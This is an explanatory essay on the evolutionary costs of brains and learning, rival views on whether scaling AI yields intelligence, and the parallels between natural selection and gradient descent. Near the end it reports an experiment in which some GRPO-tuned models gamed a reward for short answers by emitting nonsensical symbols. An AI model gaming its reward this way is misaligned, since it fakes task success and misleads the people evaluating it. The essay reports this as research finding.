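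As a crude illustration, suppose a large-brained female had both the 19 percent reduction in offspring and the 13.5 percent gain in survival. She would leave 0.81 × 1.135 = 0.92 times as many young as a small-brained female, and the larger brain would slowly die out. She would need a 23 percent gain in survival to leave as many young. The two figures come from different experiments, and the first covers only one brood, so this is not an estimate of fitness in the wild. But it shows how selection can act against a larger brain that clearly helps an animal survive, and how a somewhat more dangerous stream could reverse the result.

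Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, selected directly for learning. In each generation they offered flies orange and pineapple jelly to lay eggs on, and made one of them bitter. They then offered both jellies without the bitter ingredient and bred from the eggs laid on the one that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which jelly to avoid therefore left more descendants. The experiment ran for 51 generations, and the flies were learning better within 15.

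*A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery and Kawecki, 2003) found that larvae from the populations bred for learning competed less well for scarce food than larvae from control populations. This disadvantage appeared before the flies were old enough to use their improved ability in the egg-laying task. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) found a trade-off between learning and lifespan. Flies bred for learning had lives about 15 percent shorter, and flies bred for long life learned almost 40 percent less well when young.

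Better learning does not always bring such large disadvantages. *What are the costs of learning?* reports on parasitic wasps bred to learn quickly, which matched ordinary wasps in lifespan, fat, size and number of eggs. Their learning drifted back towards normal when the selective breeding stopped, so fast learning probably had some disadvantage too small for the other measurements to detect. Aiello also warned in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* against extending the guppy results to other animals before anyone had done similar work on them, especially on mammals such as mice.

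Even so, these experiments help narrow down why most animals are only moderate learners. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* lists three possible reasons: there may be no selection for better learning, too little heritable variation for selection to act on, or costs that exceed the benefits. Guppies and flies responded to selection within a few generations, so they already had heritable variation for somewhat better brains, and a lack of it is unlikely to be the reason in their case.

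### Animals that lose their brains

A lineage can also lose a brain it already has. *Sacculina*, a barnacle that lives on crabs, starts life as a swimming larva with limbs and a nervous system. The female larva finds a crab and injects a small clump of cells, which grows through the crab's body like a root and absorbs nutrients. The crab finds food for both of them, and the adult barnacle has no limbs, eyes or gut, and nothing resembling a brain.

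Laboratory flies have lost some of their learning ability in much the same way. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) found this in flies that had adapted to poor food. The New York Times (2014) reported that Brian Hollis and Tadeusz Kawecki forced male flies into monogamy, so that they no longer had to fight rivals or find mates. After a few dozen generations, the flies had become worse at learning. Learning ability therefore declined both when poor food made a good brain harder to sustain and when monogamy made it less useful.

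Our own genus did not evolve large brains in every species either. *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis* lived relatively late, and both had less than half the brain mass of modern humans.

### Why long childhoods are rare

A large brain also needs time to learn. In Shulman's example, a small animal has a 50 percent chance of dying every few months. If the interval is three months, about one animal in a thousand survives ten intervals, or thirty months, since (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

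If the animals cannot breed until they have finished learning, making childhood ten times as long leaves 1/512 as many alive to breed. (Shulman gave the reduction as 1,024, which is measured from the number born.) Each survivor would need 512 times as many offspring to make up for the delay, and a mouse could not have that many more offspring by getting better at finding seeds.

In safer species, far fewer animals die during the extra years of childhood. If 5 percent of a population die each year and childhood is extended from 8 years to 18, about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰) of those who reach 8 survive to 18. A large, long-lived animal that learns a lot from its group could make up that loss. The example also exaggerates the loss for animals that can breed while they are still learning, or whose learning makes them less likely to die. Humans have both advantages to some degree.

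### Would twice the brain have paid?

Patel asked Shulman why, if intelligence is so useful, evolution had not made all humans as clever as the cleverest. Shulman answered with a rough calculation:

1. The brain uses 20 percent of the body's energy, so one twice the size would use 40 percent.
2. The standard deviation of human brain size, which measures how much people typically differ from the average, is about 10 percent. Doubling the brain is therefore an increase of about eight standard deviations.
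3. The correlation between brain size and cognitive ability is about 0.25, so eight standard deviations of size should bring about two of ability.
4. Even in modern societies, which reward ability heavily, the return in income is only "one or two percent". That is modest beside the extra food the brain would need.

The first step is sound apart from the percentage. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* finds that a brain's energy use is proportional to its number of neurons, and in primates the number of neurons is proportional to brain mass. Doubling a human brain should therefore roughly double its energy use. If the rest of the body kept using 80 units of energy, the brain would use 40 out of 120, or a third. It would reach 40 percent only if the other organs used a quarter less. The burden would be greater for children, because a child whose brain already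 takes 60 percent of its resting energy would need 60 percent more energy in total.

The second step depends on how one extrapolates. Adding 10 percent of the original size each time gives ten standard deviations, while compounding increases of 10 percent gives a little over seven, so Shulman's figure of eight is reasonable. Multiplying these results by 0.25 gives between 1.8 and 2.5 standard deviations of ability. A gain of two standard deviations would move someone from the average to the top 2 or 3 percent.

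However, nobody has a brain twice the normal size, and a correlation among living people may not hold at that size. The correlation also may not be entirely causal, yet the estimate assumes that adding brain tissue has the same effect as whatever makes some people's brains larger than others'.

The conclusion depends most on the fourth step, where Shulman does not say how large an increase in ability brings the extra 1 or 2 percent. If he meant the full two standard deviations, the gain clearly would not make up for the larger brain's extra food. But economists often state the return to ability per IQ point, and two standard deviations are 30 points. At 1 percent per point, compounded, income would rise by 35 percent, and at 2 percent it would rise by 81 percent. Either increase would more than cover the 20 percent increase in food, if food rose in proportion to income and the number of children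 rose in proportion to food.

Shulman has better evidence that the advantages and disadvantages of greater intelligence were closely balanced. He argues that if a little more intelligence had been hugely valuable, we would see signs of strong and rapid selection for it in recent human history, and we don't. Patel added a disadvantage that the energy figures omit. Before caesarean sections, a baby with a brain twice as large would have killed its mother or died during birth.

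### What rarity shows

Intelligence could be rare because its benefits seldom outweigh the energy it uses, or because it is hard to evolve even where they would. AI developers should worry more about the second possibility, since cheap electricity would not help them find a design that evolution almost never produced.

Intelligence could be very hard to evolve even though it evolved on Earth, as Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Whether intelligence evolves on one in ten planets with life or one in a billion, a large enough universe will contain some planets where it does. Everyone who asks the question lives on one of those planets, so we cannot infer from our own existence which rate is right. This is an observer-selection effect, in which the evidence is biased because only certain outcomes leave anyone to collect it.

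Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. One approach is to reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. The two suppositions then predict what we see equally well. Another approach gives more weight to suppositions under which more observers exist, which favours the supposition that intelligence is common.

Evidence from other branches of the evolutionary tree largely avoids the problem, because an observer's own ancestors must have become intelligent, but other lineages on the same planet need not have. The last common ancestor of crows and humans lived more than 300 million years ago and had a small brain, yet New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs. Octopuses can solve puzzles such as opening a jar to reach a crab, though their line separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, probably when both were simple worm-like animals.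 Fairly sophisticated minds have therefore evolved several times from very unpromising beginnings.

Patel objected that if octopuses and other mammals became fairly intelligent and stopped there, the hard step might be the one from them to us. Shulman was not convinced, because he thinks a larger primate brain with more time to learn explains much of the difference. The fossil record gives some support to his view. According to Aiello, australopithecines, our relatives of 2 to 4 million years ago, had brains averaging 469 cubic centimetres, with no significant growth over a long period. Shortly after 2 million years ago, *Homo ergaster* had just over 800. Modern humans have about 1,350. Nearly all the growth took place in the last 0.5% of the time that animals have had brains. One would expect such fast growth if a change in diet or way of life had suddenly made larger brains worth having,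 but it would be surprising if the main obstacle had been finding a workable design for a larger brain.

This rapid growth could still have depended on a lucky accident. If human intelligence required some improbable change that made language possible, brains could have grown quickly afterward. Crows and octopuses never underwent that change, so their intelligence doesn't show how likely it was. The observer-selection problem therefore remains for the part of evolution that separates humans from other clever animals.

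### What a training run does not have to pay for

To the extent that intelligence is rare because of the burdens it places on animals, the objection becomes an argument for scaling. Patel argued in the interview that if larger brains made humans intelligent, and predators and hunger kept other animals from growing them, then neural networks should be able to go further, since they can train for a long time without facing predators. Shulman agreed and added that AI systems are developed in an economy with jobs such as software engineering, which depend much more on thinking than on muscles or an immune system.

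The training loss measures only prediction and contains no energy term. In a standard network that uses every parameter on every token, a parameter that contributes nothing takes as much computation as a useful one. Gradient descent therefore gains nothing by giving up accuracy to save electricity. (Developers often add weight decay, a small penalty on large parameter values, but a large value takes no more energy to multiply by than a small one.)

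Extending a model's training also has much smaller drawbacks than extending an animal's childhood. A run on ten times as many tokens takes about ten times the compute, whereas for Shulman's small animal, learning for ten times as long cut the number of survivors by a factor of 512. If a computer fails during the run, the developer can restart it from a saved copy.

This is a good answer to the objection as critics usually state it, but removing an ability's drawbacks does not make the ability useful. The monogamous flies became worse at learning because learning had stopped being useful to them. Similarly, even if reasoning has no drawbacks for a network, the network will learn to reason only if reasoning lowers the loss by more than the available shortcuts do.

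The other limit is the scaling law's diminishing returns. With the refitted constants, a tenfold increase in compute, split equally between parameters and tokens, reduces each of the two penalties by only about a third.

The developer fixes the number of parameters and training tokens before the run begins, so a narrower form of the objection applies to training. Parameters that store football results or common legal phrases are partly unavailable for other uses. A general method of reasoning has to lower the loss more than the facts and phrases it would displace, much as a larger brain has to benefit an animal more than the gut or fat it replaces. Adding parameters eases this competition, but at any given size, storing more facts may still be the easiest way to lower the loss further.

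Developers have limited money, chips, electricity and text, and they have to pay to run the finished model for its users. Unlike natural selection, they can plan ahead. A company can lose money for years because it expects a later model to be worth the expense.

But investors' patience and the size of the economy also limit how far training can scale. Shulman described how progress could stall if developers spent 100 billion dollars on training, hired the physicists and programmers they could attract from other fields, and still fell short. Spending could then grow only about as fast as the economy, and training would stop short of intelligence because the next increase in scale would cost more than anyone could pay. He thought this outcome less likely than success.

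## The case that scale adds skills but not the ability to learn

People who hold the third position think larger training runs give a model more skills but leave the process by which it learns each one about as inefficient as before. They conclude that even unlimited spending on larger runs would not produce intelligence. They disagree about what is missing, and some of their reasons contradict each other.

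### Intelligence as efficiency

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, gave this position its definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined it as how efficiently a system acquires skill at unfamiliar tasks, given what it started with and what it has experienced. In simplified form, each task contributes

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

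Skill is how well the system ends up doing the task, and generalisation difficulty is how much the task differs from what the system has practised. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with. Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. A system's intelligence is the average over a wide range of tasks.

Suppose two systems have 10 units of priors each and both score 80 percent on a new game, but one needs 90 units of experience and the other needs 990. Ignoring difficulty, the first gets 0.8/100 and the second 0.8/1,000, so the first is ten times as intelligent on this task. If the second then practised until it reached 85 percent, it would have the higher score without having become any better at learning. If its training data already contained the answers, the generalisation difficulty would be zero, and so would its measured intelligence on the task,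 even with a perfect score. A high score achieved by training on more data is therefore no evidence of intelligence on this definition. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test learning instead, and each puzzle gives a few examples of an unfamiliar rule.

Scale could still produce intelligence under this definition, because a large model that mastered a truly unfamiliar task from three examples would score very well. The definition also counts priors against a learner, so a fair comparison between people and models has to include what people inherit. Nobody knows how to measure, in the same units, what a child inherits and what a model knows at the start.

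### A compressed file and a compression program

The Skeptic in the Dwarkesh Podcast debate makes a similar distinction when he says that gradient descent, not the model, found the compression. A zip file can contain a whole encyclopedia, but it cannot compress a new book. Similarly, a low training loss shows that gradient descent can compress a lot of text, but not whether the finished model can compress anything new.

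The Skeptic also doubts that gradient descent could make the greatest discoveries, because it moves in small steps that each slightly improve the predictions. The correct equations of relativity lay among countless variations that were all equally wrong, so no series of small improvements led to them. He sees the same limit in ordinary learning. A child who hears that the sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, but a model with no training in astronomy could not learn the idea from one copy of Copernicus and would need many examples of it in many contexts.

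The Believer expects larger models to develop better ways of learning. He cites grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples starts to generalise after much more training. The Skeptic replies that grokking is still orders of magnitude less efficient than human insight.

A better reply is that a blind search can produce something that learns. Natural selection also produced the human brain in small steps, so the Skeptic's argument would imply that the brain, too, is only a record of what selection discovered. Gradient descent might likewise produce a network that can learn. GPT-3 suggests that it has, at least to some degree, because the model can pick up tasks from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. This ability is known as in-context learning. Tom Brown and colleagues, who built the model, reported in 2020 that larger models often gained more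 from such examples than smaller ones, which there would be no reason to expect if scale added only skills.

The examples in a model's input may, however, do little more than select among skills the model already has. Khurram Javed, a reinforcement-learning researcher, takes roughly this view in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026). He says that new context changes the model's state, but that the model has already learned in training what to predict in that state. The model also loses what it picked up from the text once the text leaves its input, unless another program saves it.

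### Why people might generalise better

The notice of Ilya Sutskever's December 2024 talk, *Sequence to sequence learning with neural networks*, sums up his message as "Pre-training as we know it will end". Developers were running out of text, and he expected the next systems to reason and act on their own. By November 2025 he had a more basic objection, telling Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that research was now returning with much bigger computers. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what models can do.

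Sutskever compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and goes on to have the better career. He says models are a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every programming problem they can find and then generate more. This could explain why a model that passes hard tests can also introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. He suspects developers make the problem worse by designing reinforcement-learning tasks to resemble the tests they want models to score well on.

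Evolution might explain part of the human advantage. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, and Sutskever thinks that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Since people learn these well too, he infers that people have "just better machine learning, period". He says he has ideas about the principle but cannot discuss them, so outsiders cannot judge them. He also allows that a neuron may do more computing than researchers assume. If so, people might learn well partly because their brains are larger than the usual comparison implies, which would help the case for scale.

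Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research and once worked at DeepMind, thinks the brain's advantage may lie in what it is trained to do. In December 2025 he told Patel, in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, of his "personal hunch" that AI researchers have neglected loss functions, the rules that score a learner's errors. A language model in pre-training has a single simple one. Evolution may have given the brain many, for different areas and stages of development. Together they would form a curriculum, which would be evolution's main achievement.

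Genes cannot list everything a person should care about, so Marblestone turns to a theory from the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes. On this theory, older parts of the brain have crude senses and inborn reactions, such as flinching when something small and dark darts towards you. Another part learns to predict the flinch from whatever the rest of the brain has noticed, including abstract concepts. Since the concept of a spider helps to predict flinching, hearing that there is a spider on your back can set off the same fear, even though the word is not inborn. A few simple signals could teach responses to many new situations in this way. Marblestone admits that the theory is very speculative and that it is hard to say which experiment should come next.

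He has since made a narrower claim in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), suggesting that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world. Inborn biases about faces and social standing would not help anyone predict how a protein folds. This conflicts with Sutskever's inference, which depends on people learning well even where evolution gave them no help. Sutskever's examples do not resolve this disagreement, because recent subjects can draw on old abilities. Geometry may use our sense of space, and programming may use language and planning.

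If Marblestone is right, people seem to learn efficiently partly because evolution did much of the learning beforehand. The Believer makes this point in defence of scale, describing the genome as a small, compressed record of hundreds of millions of years of experience. Pre-training would then partly stand in for that inheritance, as Amodei suggested.

### Learning from the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, blames the data and what models learn to predict. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build "world models", systems that predict how the world will change and how their own actions will affect it.

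*杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on 30 November 2026, reports Yann LeCun's comparison of the data used to train a large language model with the data a child receives through sight. The model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens at about 3 bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, for a total of 115 terabytes. LeCun rounds both amounts to 100 terabytes and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

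LeCun's conclusion does not follow from his arithmetic, because children born blind receive none of this visual data and still learn to speak and reason. His figures also weaken the complaint that models waste data, since by his count a small child has taken in about as much as a model. Sutskever draws the opposite lesson from childhood, saying that a five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. LeCun counts raw bytes, many nearly identical from one moment to the next, while Sutskever counts distinct experiences.

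*圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM：無法通往AGI* (鉅亨網, 2026) sets out another of LeCun's arguments, which does not depend on quantity. Language has a limited set of symbols, so a model can assign each one a probability, but the physical world is continuous and mostly unpredictable in its details. People about to cross a road imagine what will happen if they go now, whereas a language model, he says, repeats what people have written about such situations. Many models recommend walking to a car wash 100 metres away, even though the car has to get there too. When a model reasons in words, it compares how good each plan sounds and does not work out what state the world would be in afterwards.

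His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. If you push an open bottle of water, you know it may fall, but you cannot predict the direction or every reflection on the glass. A JEPA model converts what it observes into an abstract description that leaves out such details, then predicts the description of what comes next. A system can plan by testing possible actions on this model and choosing the one that should bring it closest to its goal. In March 2026, LeWorldModel, a JEPA model with only 15 million parameters, succeeded 96 percent of the time at Push-T, which involves pushing a T-shaped block into position. It also planned up to nearly 50 times faster than existing methods. This is good evidence that the design works on short control tasks, but these are far simpler than what general intelligence would require.

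Some researchers reply that predicting tokens can produce a world model too. Transformer reports mixed evidence for this. A network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello represented the board internally, but another that gave nearly perfect driving directions for New York had an impossible internal map of the city.

LeCun often uses driving as an example. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, while nobody has built a car that drives itself under all conditions (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). But Waymo's self-driving system does learn from the physical world, and it has driven more than 200 million miles on the road and billions in simulation, according to Transformer. Replacing text with data from the world has evidently not been enough to make it learn like a teenager, although LeCun could answer that Waymo uses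 the wrong architecture.

LeCun expects language models to remain useful for code, mathematics and communication. He also predicts that by early 2027 it will be obvious to everyone that a different approach is needed, even if nobody has the solution.

### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, objects that language models do not act and find out what happens. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. Predicting the next token does not qualify, because the prediction does not affect which token comes next. The model learns what a person would say in a situation without finding out whether saying it would work. Its parameters also do not change when a user's reply is unexpected.

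Patel pointed out that models trained by reinforcement learning do have a goal when they solve mathematics problems. Sutton answered that a system can calculate consequences from the known rules of mathematics, but has to learn what the consequences are in the physical world. He also argued that when several solutions fit the training problems, gradient descent does not favour one that generalises, so researchers have to adjust the system until it finds one that does. Training on new material also often ruins old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

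Sutton and his former student Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to work on this. They told Sequoia Capital that each parameter needs its own learned step size, so that new examples change only the parameters that should change. The network also needs a regular supply of new, randomly initialised units, and training keeps the useful ones. Javed said that developers could not add these methods to an existing model and would have to train one from scratch.

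They think continual learning is necessary because the world is far more complex than any system that has to operate in it. Nobody can teach a model in advance about every customer, colleague and machine it will encounter. Sutton calls language models an amazing breakthrough but estimates that language is only "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He gives no calculation for this figure.

David Silver, another former student of Sutton's, led DeepMind's reinforcement-learning research until 2026. His best-known evidence is AlphaZero, which in 2017 learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and beat the leading chess program Stockfish. According to Transformer, he has raised more than a billion dollars for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to reach superintelligence through experience and play alone. Unlike Sutton, he has not dismissed language models,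 and he expects them to succeed without him.

AlphaZero only partly supports Silver's case. Chess has exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can easily play unlimited practice games. Most human work lacks these features. DeepMind also trained a separate network for each game, so what the chess network learned did not help the Go network. When Patel raised the same problem about MuZero, DeepMind's later game-playing system, Sutton replied that its developers had never set out to build one agent for every game.

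Patel replies to Sutton that imitating people gives a model a starting point from which it can learn by experience. In a later Dwarkesh Podcast episode, he compared human text to fossil fuel, which runs out but did not lead civilisation to a dead end. Sutton agrees that a model could in principle start from imitation and then learn by experience. But he thinks that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge become attached to it, and others then overtake them with methods that scale better.

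### Skills learned once and copied

Inefficient learning matters less when a system has to learn only once, and a company can copy a trained network as often as it likes, while every child has to start from the beginning. Suppose a model needs 10,000 times as much practice as a person to learn bookkeeping. If a company then uses a million copies, the practice per copy is a hundredth of what each human bookkeeper needed. Sutton himself says that copying would be a "huge savings", probably more important than learning from people.

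Copying works best for skills that many jobs share, and does not teach a model the habits of one office or the faults of one machine. Cursor, which makes programming software, updates its autocomplete model from the behaviour of many users, but Javed objects that a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else. Research is even harder to teach this way, because there is no finished skill to copy before a discovery is made.

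Sutskever wants AI that both learns efficiently and can be copied. He imagines a superintelligence as something like a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows little and can learn any job. Patel added that copies of such a mind could work in every part of the economy and pool what they learned, which people cannot do. On this plan, developers would first build an efficient learner and then copy it to multiply its value, whereas present developers rely on copying to make up for inefficient learning.

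### The record of failed predictions

Sceptics have often been wrong about what neural networks could not do. The Dwarkesh Podcast debate cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, who listed features of language that neural networks should not be able to represent. At first glance, GPT-4 had none of these limitations. Pinker also gave examples of ChatGPT's lack of common sense, which GPT-4 corrected about a month later. In 2023, Patel's Skeptic named ARC as a test on which models "aren't even in the running", but ARC Prize, which runs the test, has since verified scores of about 98 percent on the original version.

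This is a good reason to distrust any claim that language models will never manage a particular task, and they may soon answer the car-wash question correctly. It is weaker evidence against the third position as a whole, because that position predicts that scale will keep adding skills. To refute it, believers in scale would have to show that larger models need less data or practice to learn something new. The position's defenders should say in advance how much improvement in learning would change their minds, because otherwise no new ability could count against their view.

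Even some leaders of the companies scaling AI are undecided. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told an interviewer that existing techniques might be enough with some innovation, but that there was a roughly 50 percent chance AI still needs one or two big ideas.

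## Does training correspond to natural selection?

The case for scale and the cost objection both compare training with evolution, and the comparison has some mathematical basis. Under certain conditions, selection changes a population's average traits in the direction that raises fitness fastest, much as gradient descent changes a model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The evolutionary biologist Russell Lande published the standard equation for the change in traits in the 1970s.

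### How selection follows a gradient

Suppose the birds in a population vary in beak length, z, and a bird with beak length z has fitness W(z). For simplicity, suppose also that each chick has the same beak length as its parent.

1. A bird with twice the average fitness contributes twice the average share of the next generation. The share of birds with beak length z is therefore multiplied by W(z)/W̄, where W̄ is the mean fitness of the population.
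2. Averaging beak length over the new shares gives the change in the mean, Δz̄ = Cov(z, W)/W̄. The covariance, Cov, is positive if birds with longer beaks tend to leave more offspring.
3. If beaks vary only a little, a graph of fitness against beak length is nearly a straight line over the lengths that exist. The covariance is then the slope of that line times V, the variance in beak length.
4. The slope of W divided by W is the slope of the natural logarithm of W. The mean therefore changes by about V times the slope of log fitness.

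The logarithm appears because only relative fitness matters. If every bird had twice as many chicks, the shares would stay the same.

Real offspring only partly resemble their parents, so V should include only the variation that they inherit. For several traits at once, the inherited variances and covariances form a table of numbers called G, and Lande's equation is

Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

where ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes for all the traits. If the inherited variance in beak length is 0.25 square millimetres and fitness rises by 4 percent per millimetre, the average beak grows by 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01 millimetres per generation, or a millimetre in 100 generations.

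The update in gradient descent has the same form:

Δθ = −η ∇L

Here θ is the list of parameters, L is the loss and η is the learning rate, which the developers choose to set the size of each step. Log fitness corresponds to the negative of the loss, and G corresponds to the learning rate. G also links traits. If the genes that lengthen beaks also lengthen legs, selection for longer beaks will produce longer legs.

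For a language model, the match between log fitness and loss can be exact. Imagine an animal that has to predict each token of a text, and whose chance of surviving each prediction equals the probability it gave to the token that came next. Its chance of surviving the whole text is the product of those probabilities, and the logarithm of that product is the total loss with its sign reversed. Lowering the loss would therefore raise the animal's log fitness by the same amount. No real animal lives like this, and most wrong guesses in nature do little harm.

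### Recent derivations and their conditions

Grimmer derives a similar equation in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* for asexual organisms whose genes vary continuously. In each generation, selection multiplies the number of organisms with each genotype by its fitness, and mutation then spreads the genotypes out at random. A group that starts with little variation moves by its variance times the gradient of log fitness. Mutation keeps adding variance, so Grimmer repeatedly picks a smaller subgroup at random to follow, which adds noise to the path. Each generation may also face different predators, just as each training step uses a different batch of text. The result has the form of mini-batch stochastic gradient descent with added noise.

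This holds only if the variation in the population is small compared with the distance over which the slope of log fitness changes. A mutation that removes an eye is too large a step for the local slope to predict its effect. The population also has to keep producing inherited variation, or G shrinks towards zero and evolution stops, however steep the slope. In a small population, chance can outweigh selection. The simple form of Lande's equation also assumes that a trait's fitness does not depend on how common the trait is.

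Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, reverses the comparison and uses machine learning to make predictions about biology. He treats the connections between genes as parameters, past selection as training data and new environments as the test. For example, an animal's nervous system might recognise the exact outline of a rattlesnake or what snakes have in common. Artificial networks with far more parameters than they need to fit their training data often do better on new data than networks with barely enough. Frank infers that organisms with more complex gene regulation should find more general solutions. He expects yeast to generalise better than bacteria, and old regulatory circuits better than recent ones.

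Frank gives a verbal argument with no new data, and one step is doubtful. When many parameter settings fit the training data equally well, gradient descent tends to find the simple ones, but selection may not. Where several solutions are equally fit, log fitness has no slope between them, so Lande's equation does not predict which one a population will reach. That depends on the noise, and mutations produce a different kind of noise from random batches of text. Frank also observes that biology tends not to penalise complexity as strongly as classical statistics does. That may be true of gene regulation, but larger brains do carry a penalty because they need more food.

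### What the equation leaves out

The equation gives the direction of the next step but not how much work it takes to find that direction. Gradient descent uses backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards through the network's calculations to find the slope of the loss for every parameter at once. Selection has no such calculation. An animal may die because of one bad gene among thousands of good ones, and its death does not identify that gene.

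*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) gives a formula that shows how large this disadvantage can be. Suppose a program estimates the gradient by making random changes to a network and measuring how much each one helps. If the network has d parameters and the program tries N changes, the expected squared error of the estimate is about d/N times the squared length of the true gradient. A single table of parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model can hold 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or about 17 million. For that table alone, the program would have to try about 17 million changes just to bring the error down to the size of the gradient. Backpropagation finds the gradient for a batch of text using about as much computation as running the model on that batch three times.

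This gives some support to the case for scale, because if natural selection could produce intelligence with such a poor source of information, training, which has a far better one, might need much less computation. But the advantage applies only to searching for low loss, and is not evidence about whether low loss requires intelligence.

Fitness also depends on rivals. A tree that grows taller than its neighbours gets more light, so taller trees leave more offspring. Once the whole wood has grown taller, each tree gets about as much light as before but has to maintain a bigger trunk, so the trees may be worse off on average even though selection favoured height at every stage. In pre-training, developers fix the loss and the text in advance, so improving the model does not make the next token harder to predict. If human intelligence grew partly because people had to outwit or cooperate with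 other clever people, pre-training lacks one of the pressures that produced it. Developers can restore some of this pressure by having models compete, as when AlphaZero trained by playing against itself.

Populations can also split into species that adapt to different ways of life, while an ordinary training run adjusts a single set of parameters.

### Training language models by mutation and selection

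Researchers have tested the comparison more directly by training language models without gradients. Their method, evolution strategies, makes many copies of one parent model, adds small random numbers to each copy's parameters, and scores the copies on a task. It then moves the parent's parameters towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly, discards the copies and starts again.

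This is a simplified form of evolution because the copies do not start their own lineages, and the new parent combines the results of the whole population. The program still learns only from scores, as in natural selection.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the method to every parameter of seven language models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 copies per round. The main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared the results with those of PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement-learning methods that do use gradients. The table gives the percentage of problems that each of five of the seven models solved.

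| Model | Before tuning | Best reinforcement-learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Across all seven models, evolution strategies raised the score by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 18 to 21 for reinforcement learning with the same number of practice evaluations. Every evolution run used the same settings, whereas the team searched for good settings for each reinforcement-learning run.

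In a second experiment, the team rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for short answers. Some of the models tuned with GRPO learned to earn this reward by answering with nonsensical symbols, but none of those tuned with evolution strategies did. Evolution strategies favour parameters that still score well when slightly altered, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that small alterations may break this kind of cheat.

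It is surprising that 30 copies were enough. Kaya and Hashemi's formula implies that, for a whole 8-billion-parameter model, the squared error of the estimated gradient would be more than 250 million times the gradient's squared length. Qiu and colleagues suggest that tuning may require changes in only a few independent directions. If so, most of the random error has little effect on the task. Pre-training has already given the model most of the relevant skills, and tuning only has to bring them out.

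A harder test is to train a model from scratch. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) introduced EGGROLL, a faster version of evolution strategies. It builds each random change from two thin tables of numbers, so that a chip can test many copies of the model at once. They used it to train a small language model with populations ranging from 2 to 1,048,576. With the largest population, the loss on new text fell to 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained with backpropagation on batches of the same size.

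But the evolved model needed about 180 times as much chip time, and the two models had different designs, so the comparison does not show that evolution strategies are the better method. Both models were very weak. In Gwern's account of how a model learns English, a loss of 3 to 4 bits per character corresponds to knowing which words exist and how punctuation works. The smallest population did much worse than the larger ones, which fits the idea that a few random changes are enough to tune a trained model but not to train one from scratch.

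EGGROLL worked better for tuning. On Countdown, it brought a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 35 percent, compared with 23 percent for GRPO with the same hardware and time. After 12 hours on 32 chips, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 13 to 30 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7 to 33 percent on the 2025 AIME. On another competition, HMMT, it improved only from 11 to 13 percent.

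Kaya and Hashemi developed an improved version in which the program compares each copy with the average of the others and tests each random change once instead of twice. They tried it on 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. Given equal time, it did significantly better than EGGROLL on 11 and significantly worse on none.

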